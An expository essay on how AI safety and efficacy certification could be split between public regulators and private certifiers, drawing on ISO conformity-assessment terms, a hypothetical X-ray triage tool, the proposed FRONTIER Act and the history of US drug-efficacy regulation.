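# Dividing AI safety and efficacy certification between public regulators and private bodies

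## What certification is and who takes part

Certification is a written statement that a product, a process or an organisation meets stated requirements. The body that issues it has assessed the evidence and is neither the maker nor the buyer. In the United States, radio transmitters and many children's products can be sold only after an outside body has tested or certified them. Certification of artificial intelligence (AI) is new, and governments are still deciding whether their own officials, private firms that charge a fee, or both should do the checking. They also have to decide what to check, since showing that an AI system is safe is different from showing that it does its job well.

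### The vocabulary

A hypothetical product helps distinguish the terms. Suppose a company sells an AI tool that reads chest X-rays as soon as the hospital takes them and moves urgent ones, such as those showing a collapsed lung, to the top of the radiologist's list. Medical-device law settles many choices in advance for real tools of this kind, but those choices are open in this example.

Most of the terms come from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), whose members are national standards organisations. ISO (2020) uses "conformity assessment" as the umbrella term and defines it as the "demonstration that specified requirements are fulfilled". The requirements may come from a regulation, a standard or a technical specification, and an assessment may find that they are not met.

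ISO sorts assessors by their relation to the thing under assessment. The company that makes the X-ray tool is the first party. A hospital that may buy the tool is a second party, because it has an interest in using it. A third party is independent of the company and has no interest in using the tool. If the company pays a consultant and controls the work, ISO still counts the result as first-party. ISO lists regulators that protect consumers among the second parties, because they represent users. But Carnahan and Phelps (2018), in *ABC's of Conformity Assessment*, a primer from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, count government meat inspection as certification, which is third-party work by definition. A third party need not be private, since a state laboratory can be as independent of the company as a commercial one.

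Testing means measuring a characteristic by a set procedure, such as running the tool on 2,000 old X-rays with known diagnoses and counting the collapsed lungs it misses. In an inspection, someone examines the thing itself and decides whether it meets the requirements, often using professional judgement. An engineer might visit the hospital and check that the alerts reach the right screen. In an audit, someone checks records and other information against rules fixed beforehand. The auditor might read the company's complaint log to see whether staff followed up each report as the rules require.

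All of this only produces evidence. Someone must still review it, decide, and issue a statement. ISO calls the statement a declaration if the maker issues it and a certification if a third party does. "Self-certification" is a contradiction under these definitions, though the phrase is common. Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald (2026) use it in *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems* for an exercise in which they rebuilt a system that reads emotions from faces and assessed it themselves against a published catalogue of criteria.

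AI researchers use "audit" just as loosely. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026), a review of work on auditing how the parts of an AI system function together, found that most of the audits had no external, independent auditor. More than half of the documents did not specify an auditor's role, and about two-thirds of the audits were concepts or proposals. Laws also provide for self-assessment more often than for independent assessment. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) counts 136 provisions, of which 90 provide for self-assessment and 30 allow an independent third party, with some offering a choice. A buyer who reads that a system has passed an audit therefore needs to know who audited it and against what requirements.

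### Accreditation, the check on the checker

A certificate is worth little if the certifier is incompetent or biased. The usual safeguard is accreditation, in which a higher body examines a certifier or laboratory and formally attests that it is competent, impartial and consistent in a particular kind of work. For example, the certifier BSI states on its own services page, *ISO/IEC 42001*, that UKAS, the United Kingdom's accreditation body, accredited it to certify organisations against ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for how organisations manage AI.

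Carnahan and Phelps explain that accreditation bodies such as UKAS declare their own conformity with an ISO standard written for them, and that peer assessment, in which staff of similar bodies examine one another, adds some confidence. According to *Global ACI*, a page from BIPM, the international weights-and-measures bureau, Global Accreditation Cooperation took over the two older international accreditation networks on 1 January 2026. Unless a government steps in, the chain of outside checks ends with accreditation bodies vouching for one another.

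Accreditation is optional for certifiers by default, and ISO advises that a certifier without it is not necessarily disreputable. But governments sometimes recognise or accredit certifiers themselves. The US workplace-safety agency, OSHA, recognises and audits the private laboratories that assess products for workplaces. For AI, *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance* describes a 2026 framework in Dubai's financial centre that relies on a data protection commissioner's power to accredit certifiers, and bills in Nigeria and Kenya under which a regulator would accredit AI auditors.

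### Certifying a product and certifying a company

A product certificate attests that a specific version of a tool meets specific requirements, while a management-system certificate covers how an organisation runs itself. The two are easy to confuse in a sales brochure. ISO/IEC 42001, the best-known AI certificate, is a management-system certificate.

ISO published ISO/IEC 42001, its standard for managing AI, in December 2023. *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (2026) describes its contents as a cycle of planning, doing, checking and correcting, plus 38 controls grouped under nine objectives. An organisation must assess its AI risks and, where a system could seriously affect people, the impact on them. Certification is voluntary and typically lasts three years, with annual audits in between. ISO (2025) issued a separate standard for certifiers, ISO/IEC 42006, because auditors of AI management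 need specialised knowledge.

None of this requires the auditor to measure how well a given system works. ISO (2023) describes the standard as a way of managing risk across an organisation "rather than looking at the details of specific AI applications". *CEDAR-42001* (2026), which proposes adding a separate technical diagnosis to the audit of AI in physical systems such as robotaxis, states outright that the standard does not certify that a deployed system is safe or secure. A hospital that sees the certificate on the X-ray company's website learns that the company has procedures for finding and handling faults, and that an outsider has looked at them. This is useful to know, but the certificate does not show how many collapsed lungs the tool misses.

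Working directly on a system reveals other problems. When Autischer and colleagues assessed their emotion-reading model, they found that the original datasets had too little information on race and age to judge its fairness. Technical tests then showed that it performed unevenly. They corrected both problems, but they only had time to cover two of the catalogue's six dimensions, and they were assessing their own model.

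The same confusion between company and product arises in food packaging. European Accreditation's *Question 33.10 Product References Primary Packaging* (2017) bars a firm with a certified management system from putting the certification mark on primary packaging, such as a tomato can or milk bottle. The firm may print a statement there, as long as it refers to the management system and not to the product.

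### Who takes part

The legislature decides which products need an assessment and who may carry it out. A regulator turns the statute into working rules, watches the market and punishes breaches. Standards bodies such as ISO write the technical requirements, but ISO does not issue certificates. Accreditation bodies vet the certifiers, and the certifiers assess the developer, who usually pays them. The buyer, here a hospital, relies on the result.

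In *A Five-Layer Framework for AI Governance*, Agarwal and Nene (2025) assign laws to governments and multilateral organisations, standards and assessment procedures to standards organisations, measuring tools to researchers and industry, and certification to developers and auditors. The scheme is a useful starting point, but real organisations take on work from more than one of these groups. BSI, for example, sells copies of the standard, training in it, a pre-certification assessment and the certificate, and governments run their own certification programmes.

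That map has no layer for patients. A patient being X-rayed did not choose the tool and may not know it exists. A patient whose scan moves down the list because the tool wrongly flagged someone else's did not choose it either. Neither can take their business elsewhere, so any protection they get has to come from the other participants.

### One product, from standard to later inspection

Before anyone can pass or fail the X-ray tool, someone has to set the standard it must meet. The standard might require the tool to catch 95 of every 100 collapsed lungs and wrongly flag no more than 5 of every 100 healthy chests. Carnahan and Phelps advise writing requirements in terms of performance. For example, requiring a water pipe to withstand a given pressure, rather than to be made of copper, leaves the maker free to choose the material. They also warn against incomplete standards, such as one for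 the electrical safety of coffee pots that covers the cord but omits the heating element. An X-ray standard that covered only clear images of standing adults would also be incomplete, since the sickest patients often cannot stand.

A private committee of manufacturers and radiologists could write the test method. The pass mark is harder to delegate because it sets how many missed emergencies the public will tolerate, so a regulator might set it itself. Leaving everything to the market also has a drawback. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank et al., 2025) cites a dataset of more than 1,400 AI-related standards and reports that firms do not know which to follow or whom to hire to check them.

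The next step is the test, which the company's own engineers, a commercial laboratory or a public laboratory could run. Public and private bodies could also share this step. A health agency could keep a collection of X-rays secret, so that no developer can train on them, while private laboratories run the tool on them and report the scores. Under American law on children's products, independent laboratories already do the testing, and the Consumer Product Safety Commission enforces the rules with penalties, import checks and recalls.

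A certifier reviews the evidence in the test report and issues or refuses a certificate for a stated version and use. A public agency could do this itself or approve private bodies to do it, as the US Federal Communications Commission does for radio transmitters. Alternatively, the law could accept the company's own declaration. Carnahan and Phelps consider a declaration suitable where a failure would do little harm, or where penalties exist and bad products can be removed from the market. Missing a collapsed lung can kill the patient, which is a reason to use an outside certifier here.

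Before buying the tool, the hospital can run its own second-party check by testing it on last year's scans. The state can forbid the sale of tools without a certificate, or it can keep certification voluntary and put its name on the label, as the US Environmental Protection Agency does with Energy Star, where private certifiers assess the products. A private body can withhold its approval but cannot ban the tool.

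The old test results may no longer hold after the hospital buys a new X-ray machine or the company updates its model. ISO's term for repeating the checks after certification is "surveillance". The certifier can do this, and the Federal Communications Commission requires its private certifiers to test samples of the products they have certified and to report every year. If the tool falls short, the certifier can suspend or withdraw the certificate, but the hospital can keep using the tool unless the law makes the certificate a condition of use. Only the state can impose fines or compel a recall.

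### Why governments consider sharing the work

To do all of this alone, a regulator would need radiologists, statisticians and machine-learning engineers for the X-ray tool, and different specialists for the next product, such as hiring software. Few agencies have such staff, and AI companies compete for the same people. Private certifiers can spread the cost of specialists over many clients.

The regulator also cannot take the company's word, because a developer gains sales by describing its product too favorably and may lose them by being frank. Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues (2026) point out in *Closing the AI Trust Gap* that a firm that publishes its system's weaknesses reveals them to competitors and to lawyers who may sue it, while a rival that stays quiet avoids those risks.

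Good and bad suppliers market themselves to buyers in much the same way. Papakonstantinou and colleagues compare the result to the economist George Akerlof's "market for lemons", in which buyers who cannot tell good goods from bad discount every seller's claims, so better quality is no longer profitable. They cite a 2026 survey of 56 venture-capital practitioners, in which 73% thought that companies with stronger responsible-AI practices were likely to do better financially, but only 14% rated their own ability to assess the risks as good. The sample is small, and the Digital Trust Council, which published the paper, advocates certification. Still, few of these investors felt able to assess the risks, even though they should be better placed than most hospitals to judge an AI supplier.

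As of December 2026, the European Union has a general AI law, the AI Act, which requires outside certification for some systems and lets the makers of others assess their own. Early in 2026, Autischer and colleagues reported that the technical standards meant to support the Act were still incomplete. In the United States, laws and bills from 2026 provide for private verifiers, licensed or designated by the government, to assess the developers of the most capable models.

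## Telling safety claims from performance claims

The maker of the X-ray tool might claim in a brochure that the tool is safe, that it catches 95 of every 100 collapsed lungs, and that patients get treatment sooner in hospitals that have it. These claims need different evidence, and different people suffer if they are false. A legislature therefore has to sort them before deciding who should check them.

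### What the words mean

Nearly every useful product carries some risk, so "safe" in law means the risk is acceptably low. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2017/745*, which covers medical devices, defines risk as the combination of the probability and severity of harm. Under this definition, an X-ray tool that freezes for a minute every week could be less risky than one that attaches a scan to the wrong patient once a year.

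Someone has to decide how much risk is acceptable, but *Bounding the Black Box* (2026), which proposes a statistical method for certifying AI, reports that no major framework for regulating AI puts a number on it. Developers can avoid needing a number by comparing one system with another. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) separates absolute claims, such as that a system is "acceptably safe" for summarising documents in approved offices, from marginal claims, such as that it is at least as safe as the previous version. A marginal claim is easier to test, but it gives little assurance if the previous version was dangerous.

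Performance is a device's ability to do what its maker says it is for, so a company that promises less has less to prove. EU law also defines "clinical benefit" as a positive effect on someone's health, on the way staff manage patients, or on public health.

American device law uses the term "safety and effectiveness" rather than "safety and efficacy". The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA, 2012) treats a device as effective if it gives clinically significant results in a significant portion of the patients it is meant for. The evidence should come mainly from well-controlled studies. Researchers would call a benefit shown in such a study "efficacy" and reserve "effectiveness" for a benefit in ordinary use.

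The X-ray tool could succeed on one of these measures and fail on the next. It might show good performance on old scans, flagging 95 of 100 collapsed lungs. It might also show efficacy in a trial at a teaching hospital, where patients with a collapsed lung get treatment 20 minutes sooner and fewer of them die. But it would have no effectiveness at a small hospital where nobody watches the list at night, so patients wait as long as they did before.

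A single product can also score differently on safety and performance. *A Novel Evaluation Benchmark for Medical LLMs* (2025) scored large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind chatbots, separately on safety and effectiveness in medical situations. MedGPT, a model built for medicine, did well on both, while every general-purpose model scored lower on safety than on effectiveness. A single average would have hidden this gap, though its size means little because the safety questions may have been harder.

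### The argument for separating them

One view is that the state should ensure that products are safe and leave buyers, reviewers and private certifiers to find out which ones work. Someone who buys a useless product loses money but can complain and buy something else next time, while someone hurt by another person's purchase had no say in it. Public agencies could then save their few specialists for the dangerous cases. They also would not keep a product from people who wanted it merely because its maker could not yet prove that it helped.

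The argument assumes that the buyer bears the loss, which is sometimes true. *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (Raji, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) describes ScaleFactor, a start-up that claimed its AI could replace accountants for small businesses. Former employees said that dozens of human accountants did most of the work. Some customers received books full of errors and had to hire accountants again, so they bore most of the loss themselves.

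In many of the other cases that Raji and colleagues collected, the buyer and the victim were different people. Michigan ran a system called MiDAS that falsely flagged more than 20,000 cases of unemployment-benefit fraud. One person it flagged, Brian Russell, had to file for bankruptcy, and the state took two years to clear him. Landlords buy tenant-screening reports, but when one report wrongly listed an arrest record for Davone Jackson, he lost the chance of low-income housing and spent nearly a year in a motel room with his nine-year-old daughter.

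The argument also assumes that buyers can judge what they buy. Papakonstantinou and colleagues concede that many buyers decide on price, convenience, speed or brand. Large buyers are not always more careful. In 2015 a testing company used voice recognition to look for people who had sat English exams in the UK on behalf of visa applicants. It classified 58% of 58,459 tests as invalid and another 39% as questionable. According to the National Audit Office, the British interior ministry started cancelling visas even though it lacked the expertise to validate these results and had not sought an expert opinion on them. Of the 12,500 people who appealed their immigration decisions, 3,600 won.

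Even a buyer who wants to check may not know what to look for. Amazon said police should set its face-recognition service to report only matches with at least 95% or 99% confidence. But Raji and colleagues found that Amazon had promoted the service with settings of 80% or 85% and put the advice to use higher ones in manuals that users did not read. When the American Civil Liberties Union tested the service at its default setting, the service falsely matched 28 members of Congress with people in a database of mugshots.

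Supporters of separation can reply that the law already punishes sellers of products that do not work. The US Federal Trade Commission can act against misleading claims without proving that the seller meant to deceive. A buyer can also sue for breach of warranty, though compensation is roughly limited to the value of the sale. An injured bystander has to rely on product liability, but according to Raji and colleagues, defective software had never led to a product liability verdict as of 2022, partly because courts had not settled whether software counts as a product. These remedies suit buyers who want a refund much better than bystanders with more serious losses, such as a tenant who has lost a home.

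It is still reasonable to assume that buyers will not supply the checks needed to protect outsiders from harm. Someone other than the buyer and the seller therefore needs a reason to care about the test results, though the tests do not have to be run by a public official.

### When failing to work is the danger

Raji and colleagues object to separating safety claims from performance claims. They argue that policy debates about AI tend to assume that the systems work and then ask whether they are fair, explainable or too powerful. In the cases they describe, people were harmed because the systems did not work.

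The X-ray tool shows how a performance claim becomes a safety claim. Suppose 10,000 patients have chest X-rays and 100 of them have a collapsed lung. The company advertises a sensitivity of 95%, which means the tool should flag 95 of those 100 patients and miss 5. If its real sensitivity is 80%, it misses 20, so 15 more people with a collapsed lung wait in the ordinary queue than the company's figure implies.

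Whether the 15 patients are worse off than they would be without the tool depends on how much the hospital relies on it. With no tool, all 100 would wait in that queue, so even the weaker tool moves 80 of them forward. But if the hospital believes the advertised figure and decides that unflagged scans can wait until morning, the 15 patients wait all night.

The hospital could easily overlook the shortfall. If the tool also wrongly flags 5% of the 9,900 patients without a collapsed lung, it classifies 9,500 of the 10,000 patients correctly at the advertised sensitivity and 9,485 at the real one, so its overall accuracy drops only from 95% to 94.85%. Testing sensitivity directly is better, since even a tool that never flagged anyone would be 99% accurate. But a small hospital may have only 20 past cases of collapsed lung to test on. The weaker tool would miss 4 of them on average, although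 about 7% of the time it would miss one or none and look as good as advertised.

The US Food and Drug Administration already counts a diagnostic device's errors as risks. Its *Factors to Consider When Making Benefit-Risk Determinations in Medical Device Premarket Approval* (2019) includes among the harms of such a device missed illnesses, which can leave a patient untreated, and false alarms, which can lead to unnecessary treatment.

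When a writing assistant performs badly, by contrast, the user reads a dull draft, rewrites it and cancels the subscription. Raji and colleagues want adequate assessment of whether a system works to be a minimum requirement for any mass deployment, but their evidence does not support a requirement that broad. They started from a database of more than 800 AI controversies and kept 283 from 2012 to 2021 in which a failure of the technology reportedly caused harm. The sample therefore excludes products that worked and products that failed without hurting anyone. The cases show who is harmed when some systems fail, but not how often AI products fail or how many of the failures matter.

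A law can separate safety claims from performance claims by what happens when a part fails. Ståhl and Romani (2026), in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers*, imagine a forklift with an AI system that should detect an imminent collision and brake. A worker steps out from behind some boxes, the system does not recognise a person, and the brake never engages. The system endangers the worker only by failing to perform. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July 2026, a "safety component" includes a part whose failure or malfunction endangers people's health and safety or property. According to the European Parliament's summary, AI that only assists users or optimises performance does not automatically face the Act's strict rules if its failure poses no such risk. Ståhl and Romani fear that narrowing the definition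 further could leave out AI-supported braking. A maker of driver aids could try to argue that its product only assists the user.

### Acceptable risk depends on benefit

Even a perfect measurement of harm would not be enough to decide whether a product is safe, because people accept more risk for a larger benefit. The FDA's guidance describes a hypothetical implant for patients with a severe chronic condition who have tried every other treatment. About 75% would benefit substantially, and 1% would die from the surgery. The agency says it would probably approve the device, but the same death rate would be unacceptable for a product with a much smaller benefit, such as a writing assistant.

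Under the FDA's regulations, there is reasonable assurance that a device is safe when its probable benefits to health outweigh its probable risks. A device that doesn't benefit patients therefore fails the safety test if it carries any risk. The European rules, in *General Safety and Performance Requirements* (2020), likewise accept risks only "when weighed against the benefits to the patient". The FDA also considers which other treatments exist, so the risk it accepts in the only treatment for a disease may be too high once others are available.

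A bill now before the US Congress would apply similar reasoning to the most capable general-purpose models. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would make the largest developers hire an independent verification organisation (IVO), a private body licensed by the government, to assess how they manage catastrophic risk. Catastrophic risk is, roughly, the risk that a model will materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or destroys more than $1 billion of property. The bill defines acceptable mitigation as mitigation "adequate to ensure that the anticipated benefits" of a model "outweigh its level of catastrophic risk", considering the probability and size of both. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, one of the bill's two lead sponsors, calls this definition the benchmark for the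 IVO's assessment.

Even an IVO that certified only safety would therefore have to judge benefits. Suppose two models are equally likely to help someone make a biological weapon, but one writes slightly better advertising copy than its rivals and the other greatly speeds up vaccine design. Under this definition, the same precautions could be adequate for the vaccine model but not for the advertising model. The assessor would need a forecast of how many vaccines the model will produce and how much they will help, which would most likely come from the developer.

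Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, objects in the group's statement *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* that the bill leaves AI companies to weigh the costs and benefits of releasing a high-risk model. He points out that they have a strong incentive to release it. The IVO would review the developer's precautions, but the company would still make the first decision.

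It is also difficult to combine a model's risks into the overall judgement that the bill's definition requires. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) finds that developers' safety frameworks mostly judge risks one at a time, based on whether a model has reached a given level of dangerous capability. They often do not explain how to combine several risks, or whether one unacceptable risk makes the whole model unacceptable.

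The comparison with medical devices is also limited because a patient who accepts the risks of an implant expects to benefit from it and can refuse the surgery. With a frontier model, much of the benefit goes to customers and shareholders, while the victims of an attack carried out with its help may never have used it. Even if the model's total benefits exceed its total risks, the people at risk may get none of the benefits.

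However, not every certificate has to include this weighing. *Bounding the Black Box* proposes that a public authority first set an acceptable probability of failure and the range of conditions that the test must cover. The developer then uses statistical tests to show that the system stays within the limit. The paper applies the method to an automatic emergency braking system. The authority has to consider how much the brakes benefit drivers and pedestrians when it chooses the limit, but the developer can then test their safety without judging that benefit, provided that someone can define failure in advance. The paper leaves general-purpose models as an open problem.

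### Models without a single purpose

The U.S. Code (2010) requires a medical device's safety and effectiveness to be judged for the people and conditions of use named in its labelling. A general-purpose model can both write wedding speeches and sort X-ray reports, and passing a test of one task does not show that it can do the other. Its efficacy is therefore undefined until someone names a use. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (2025) considers such models poor targets for regulation for a similar reason, since no single regulatory objective fits all their uses.

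Companies can also decline to state a use for their products. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) notes that general chatbots often carry disclaimers saying that they are not medical software, which makes a medical purpose difficult or even impossible to prove. But EU device law determines a product's intended purpose from its advertising and sales statements as well as its label and instructions. A company that advertised its chatbot as a way to diagnose rashes would therefore have trouble denying a medical purpose, despite a disclaimer. The law is harder to apply to a company that makes no such claim, even if users ask its chatbot about rashes.

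The obvious place to check efficacy is the application, because its builder has named a use that a certifier can test for. According to *Regulatory Science Innovation for Generative AI and Large Language Models* (2025), it is unclear how the EU's medical device rules apply to an LLM with no clear medical purpose, but an application built on it for a medical purpose does qualify as a device. But *Participatory Assessment of Large Language Model Applications in an Academic Medical Center* (2025) explains that the rules cover a device's whole development, including the stages before anyone adapted the model to medicine. A small company that rents a model from a large one may know little about those stages.

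Some dangers do not depend on the use the maker names. A model that can help someone make a biological weapon is dangerous even if its maker sells it as a writing assistant. General-purpose models therefore lend some support to separating safety and efficacy assessments, since one assessor could examine the model for catastrophic risk while others test each application for efficacy. The FRONTIER Act's definition would undo part of this division, because the IVO would have to estimate the benefits of the whole model across uses that nobody has listed.

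The two kinds of claim also need different evidence. An assessor can test performance by running the system and counting its successes, but the claim about weapons is that the model will not do something. If a model refuses all of 3,000 dangerous requests, an assessor can say with 95% confidence that it would comply with fewer than about 1 in 1,000 requests of the same kind. An attacker, though, will look for a different kind of request. *Position* (2026) argues that behavioural tests cannot establish that a hidden property is absent, and that laws are starting to demand such assurance. A certifier who is good at measuring accuracy may therefore be poorly equipped to assess safety claims.

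### A test for sorting claims

The words "safety" and "performance" do not sort claims reliably, so it is better to consider what would happen if a claim were false. The main questions are whom it would hurt, whether the buyer can check the claim before relying on it, whether anyone can undo the harm, and whether the people who would be harmed chose the product.

If only the buyer would lose, and the buyer can check the claim and get the money back, the law can leave checking to the buyer and punish false advertising. If outsiders would suffer irreversible harm, an independent body should check the claim before the product goes into use, even if the brochure lists it under performance. ScaleFactor's customers fall in between, because the loss was mostly theirs but they could not easily see who was doing their accounts. A voluntary certificate could help buyers like them.

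| Claim | Whom it hurts if false | Can the buyer check? | Can anyone undo the harm? | Did they choose the product? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A writing assistant drafts good letters | The user | Yes, by reading them | Yes | Yes |
| The X-ray tool catches 95% of collapsed lungs | Patients | Partly, with enough old scans | Often not | No |
| A tenant-screening tool reports accurate records | Applicants | Partly, but with little reason to | Only in part | No |
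| A frontier model will not help make a weapon | The public | No | No | No |

The X-ray tool and the frontier model need an outside check, but the writing assistant does not. A law about "safety" would be most likely to miss the tenant-screening tool, because the tool injures nobody physically and its maker advertises its accuracy. That accuracy claim still needs an independent check. The landlord has little reason to look for mistakes, because a wrongly rejected applicant goes away and another moves in, and correcting the record later does not make up for a year the rejected applicant spent in a motel.

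The test applies to claims, so one product can need an outside check for some claims and not for others. A software company can try a frontier model's coding ability on its own work, so it needs no certificate for that. But it cannot find out whether the same model would help a stranger make a weapon. Whether a claim needs a check also depends on how the product is used. If a clinic starts using the writing assistant to summarise patients' notes, the claim that it writes good summaries needs an outside check, because a summary that omits an allergy could kill a patient who never chose the software.

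## How drug, pesticide and health-app rules split safety from efficacy

From 1938 to 1962, American law divided the checking of new medicines much as supporters of separation would like. The FDA judged whether a drug was safe, and doctors judged whether it worked, with help from a private reviewer run by their professional association. Congress then ended this division, but American pesticide law still uses a version of it, and in Germany a health app has to pass separate checks of its safety and its benefits.

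### A private judge of medicines

In 1937 an untested medicine called Elixir Sulfanilamide killed more than 100 Americans. FDA's *Celebrating 50 Years of Drug Regulations* recounts how Congress responded with a 1938 law that made companies give the agency evidence of a new drug's safety before selling it. If the agency did not intervene within 60 days, the company could start selling the drug. The law did not require evidence that the drug worked.

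Even so, the FDA could not separate safety from efficacy. When a company claimed that its drug treated a deadly condition that already had an effective treatment, the agency also expected proof that the new drug worked. It reasoned that an ineffective drug is unsafe if a patient takes it instead of a proven one. The X-ray tool's missed cases are a safety problem for the same reason.

For most other drugs, the main outside judge of usefulness was the Council on Pharmacy and Chemistry, which the American Medical Association (AMA) had set up in 1905. Fishbein, who later edited the association's journal, explains in *The American Medical Association's Work for Consumer Protection* that the Council began by advising the journal's editor on which medicines to advertise. A laboratory checked what the products contained, the Council published a yearly book of those it accepted, and the journal refused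 to advertise the rest.

The AMA paid for the examinations with earnings from its publications, and did not charge manufacturers for them or the public for the results. This avoided the most obvious conflict of interest, a company paying for its own verdict, but the journal still earned money from the companies whose products the Council accepted. According to the Center for the Study of Tobacco and Society's *Diabetic Bread, Goat Milk Formula, Soda, Sun Lamps, and Cigarettes*, drug advertising paid for a growing share of the AMA's operating expenses after 1924.

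A better way to pay for this kind of work is hard to find. The economist Sam Peltzman discusses why in a footnote to his study of drug law, *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973). If a private evaluator sells its findings to doctors, those who haven't paid can learn them from those who have. If it sells them to drug companies, doctors may not believe them. Advertising avoided both problems, but the AMA risked losing an advertiser with each refusal.

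The AMA ended its seal of acceptance in 1955. The way it funded the seal probably contributed, since the association was turning away advertisers who could legally sell the same drugs and promote them elsewhere. It continued to evaluate drugs, and Peltzman describes its programme in the early 1970s as the largest outside government. But a poor evaluation no longer automatically barred a company from advertising in the association's journal.

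### Why Congress added efficacy

In 1959 Senator Estes Kefauver opened hearings on the drug industry. Witnesses alleged that companies made small changes to existing drugs, patented them and promoted them with exaggerated claims. Doctors chose the drugs but did not pay for them, so they had less reason than a buyer to be sceptical. A former medical director of a drug company testified that the companies "market so many of their failures". By the time a doctor found out a product was poor, the company had two new ones to replace it.

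Peltzman doubts that these complaints about wasted money would have led Congress to change the law without thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects in thousands of children around the world. Frances Kelsey, the FDA medical officer who reviewed the application, refused to approve the drug because the clinical evidence was insufficient, but the company had already given it to nearly 20,000 American patients without the agency's knowledge. The FDA identified 17 American cases of birth defects.

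Congress added an efficacy requirement in response to the thalidomide disaster, although the existing safety law had already kept the drug from general sale. The 1962 amendments required substantial evidence of effectiveness from adequate and well-controlled clinical investigations by qualified experts. The FDA now had to approve each drug, so a company could no longer start selling one because the agency had missed a deadline. Congress also moved control of prescription-drug advertising from the Federal Trade Commission to the FDA, so one agency could compare a company's claims with its evidence.

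### Reviewing 24 years of drugs

The new law also applied to drugs that the FDA had approved for safety alone since 1938. About 4,000 were still on the market, and the agency did not have the staff to review them. In June 1966 it hired the National Academy of Sciences, a private body of scientists, to examine the evidence.

The Academy recruited 180 specialists and divided them into 30 panels of six, covering fields such as allergy, surgery and psychiatry. According to the National Academies' *The Drug Efficacy Study 1966-1969* (2013), the panels used manufacturers' submissions, further evidence they requested from the manufacturers, the FDA's files and the medical literature. They did not run new trials. They judged each claim for a drug separately, so they could find a drug effective for one illness but not for another.

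In three years, the panels covered about 3,400 formulations with 16,000 approved uses, or more than 500 uses for each six-person panel. Only 12% of the drugs were effective for every claim their makers made, and 40% of the claims were rated below "effective".

To remove a drug from sale, the FDA had to turn the panels' rating into a legal decision, and it let companies request a hearing before it withdrew an approval. Some companies went to court. The FDA also needed a plain yes or no, but the panels had used intermediate ratings, including "effective, but", and had to re-evaluate the drugs with that rating in 1971. The FDA considered new data, designed further trials where necessary, and had completed 98% of the work by 1984. It concluded that about one-third of the drugs approved between 1938 and 1962 were ineffective.

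Some cases lasted much longer. FDA's *Drug Efficacy Study Implementation (DESI)* lists a May 2026 final decision on a group of hormone combinations, almost 57 years after the panels finished. Five entries are still open, including one on amphetamines. Under FDA policy, drugs can stay on the market while their cases are open, so companies had little reason to hurry.

The study is good evidence that a public regulator can hire private experts to judge efficacy. The Academy chose the reviewers and worked under a contract with the FDA, so it did not depend on the manufacturers for future work. Enforcement, which only the government could do, was the slow part. A legislature that requires proof of benefit only after AI products have spread should expect similar delays, because companies will have sales to defend and users will not want to lose the product.

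The one-third figure may overstate the share of drugs that did not work. The FDA classified a drug as ineffective if it lacked substantial evidence that it worked, and a company might never have run a good trial of an old drug that did. Still, doctors had prescribed these drugs for years without that evidence, and the private market had not made the companies produce it.

### The economists' case against the 1962 law

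Peltzman argued that the efficacy requirement had cost patients far more than it saved them. He started from a sharp fall in the number of new chemical entities, which are drugs whose single active chemical has not been on the market before. Companies introduced an average of 41.5 a year from 1951 to 1962, but only 16.1 a year from 1963 to 1970.

To estimate how much of the fall the law caused, Peltzman built a statistical model of the number of new drugs before 1962, based on the number of prescriptions sold, spending on doctors and the stock of drugs already available. The model predicted about 41 new drugs a year after 1962 if nothing else had changed, so he attributed the whole difference between that prediction and the actual number to the law. He had only 15 years of data to fit the model, but a comparison with Britain supports his conclusion. The United States introduced 1.13 times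 as many new drugs as Britain in 1960–61, but only 0.52 times as many in 1966–71.

A drop in new drugs would be beneficial if the missing drugs were useless. Peltzman could not study drugs that were never sold, so he looked at demand for drugs introduced just before the law. If companies had misled doctors with exaggerated claims, doctors should have prescribed those drugs less as they gained experience with them. But new chemical entities from 1960–62 held an average of 8.3% of the prescriptions in their categories one year after their introduction and still held 8.3% three years later. Their prices relative to other drugs fell only slightly.

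Peltzman then valued the losses using consumer surplus, which is the difference between what buyers are willing to pay for something and what they do pay. If a patient would pay $5 for a pill that costs $2, the surplus is $3. If the pill turns out to be worth only $1, the patient has wasted $1. For one year's new drugs before 1962, he estimated a surplus of $43 million in the first year on the market and waste of $0.4 million.

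The benefits of a new drug continue for years, so he added up their present value. Each year's new drugs were worth about $491 million to consumers before the law and $82 million after it. He allowed for shorter-lived benefits and weaker price competition, and concluded that the law cost consumers about as much as a 5–10% tax on all their drug purchases.

Peltzman also checked whether experts disagreed with ordinary buyers. Many large hospitals had committees that chose which drugs to stock, so hospitals should have been harder to fool. New drugs from 1960–62 did sell less well in hospitals at first, taking 5.6% of hospital sales in their categories compared with 14% of other sales. But after four years the hospital share had risen to 11.8% while the share elsewhere had hardly changed, so the hospitals had moved towards the view of ordinary doctors.

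The AMA's evaluations fit Peltzman's conclusion less well. He counted a drug as doubtful if the AMA suggested that it might not work or that a cheaper drug would do as well. By this broad measure, 16 of 80 new drugs from 1960–62 were doubtful, compared with 9 of 94 from 1964–70. The rate fell from 20% to about 10%, though with so few drugs the difference could be due to chance. Peltzman pointed out that the money wasted on doubtful drugs was a similar fraction of the total benefit in both periods. He concluded that the law had reduced waste mainly by reducing the number of new drugs overall, and that an arbitrary quota would have had much the same effect.

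### How well the estimate holds up

Peltzman found trivial waste while the FDA found that one-third of the older drugs were ineffective, partly because the two studies covered different products. Peltzman's main estimates cover only new chemical entities. In the years before the law, companies also introduced about 298 other new drugs a year, most of them combinations of existing ones. He found the data on these too poor to use, assumed that they gave consumers no net benefit, and left open the possibility that the law had helped the people who bought them.

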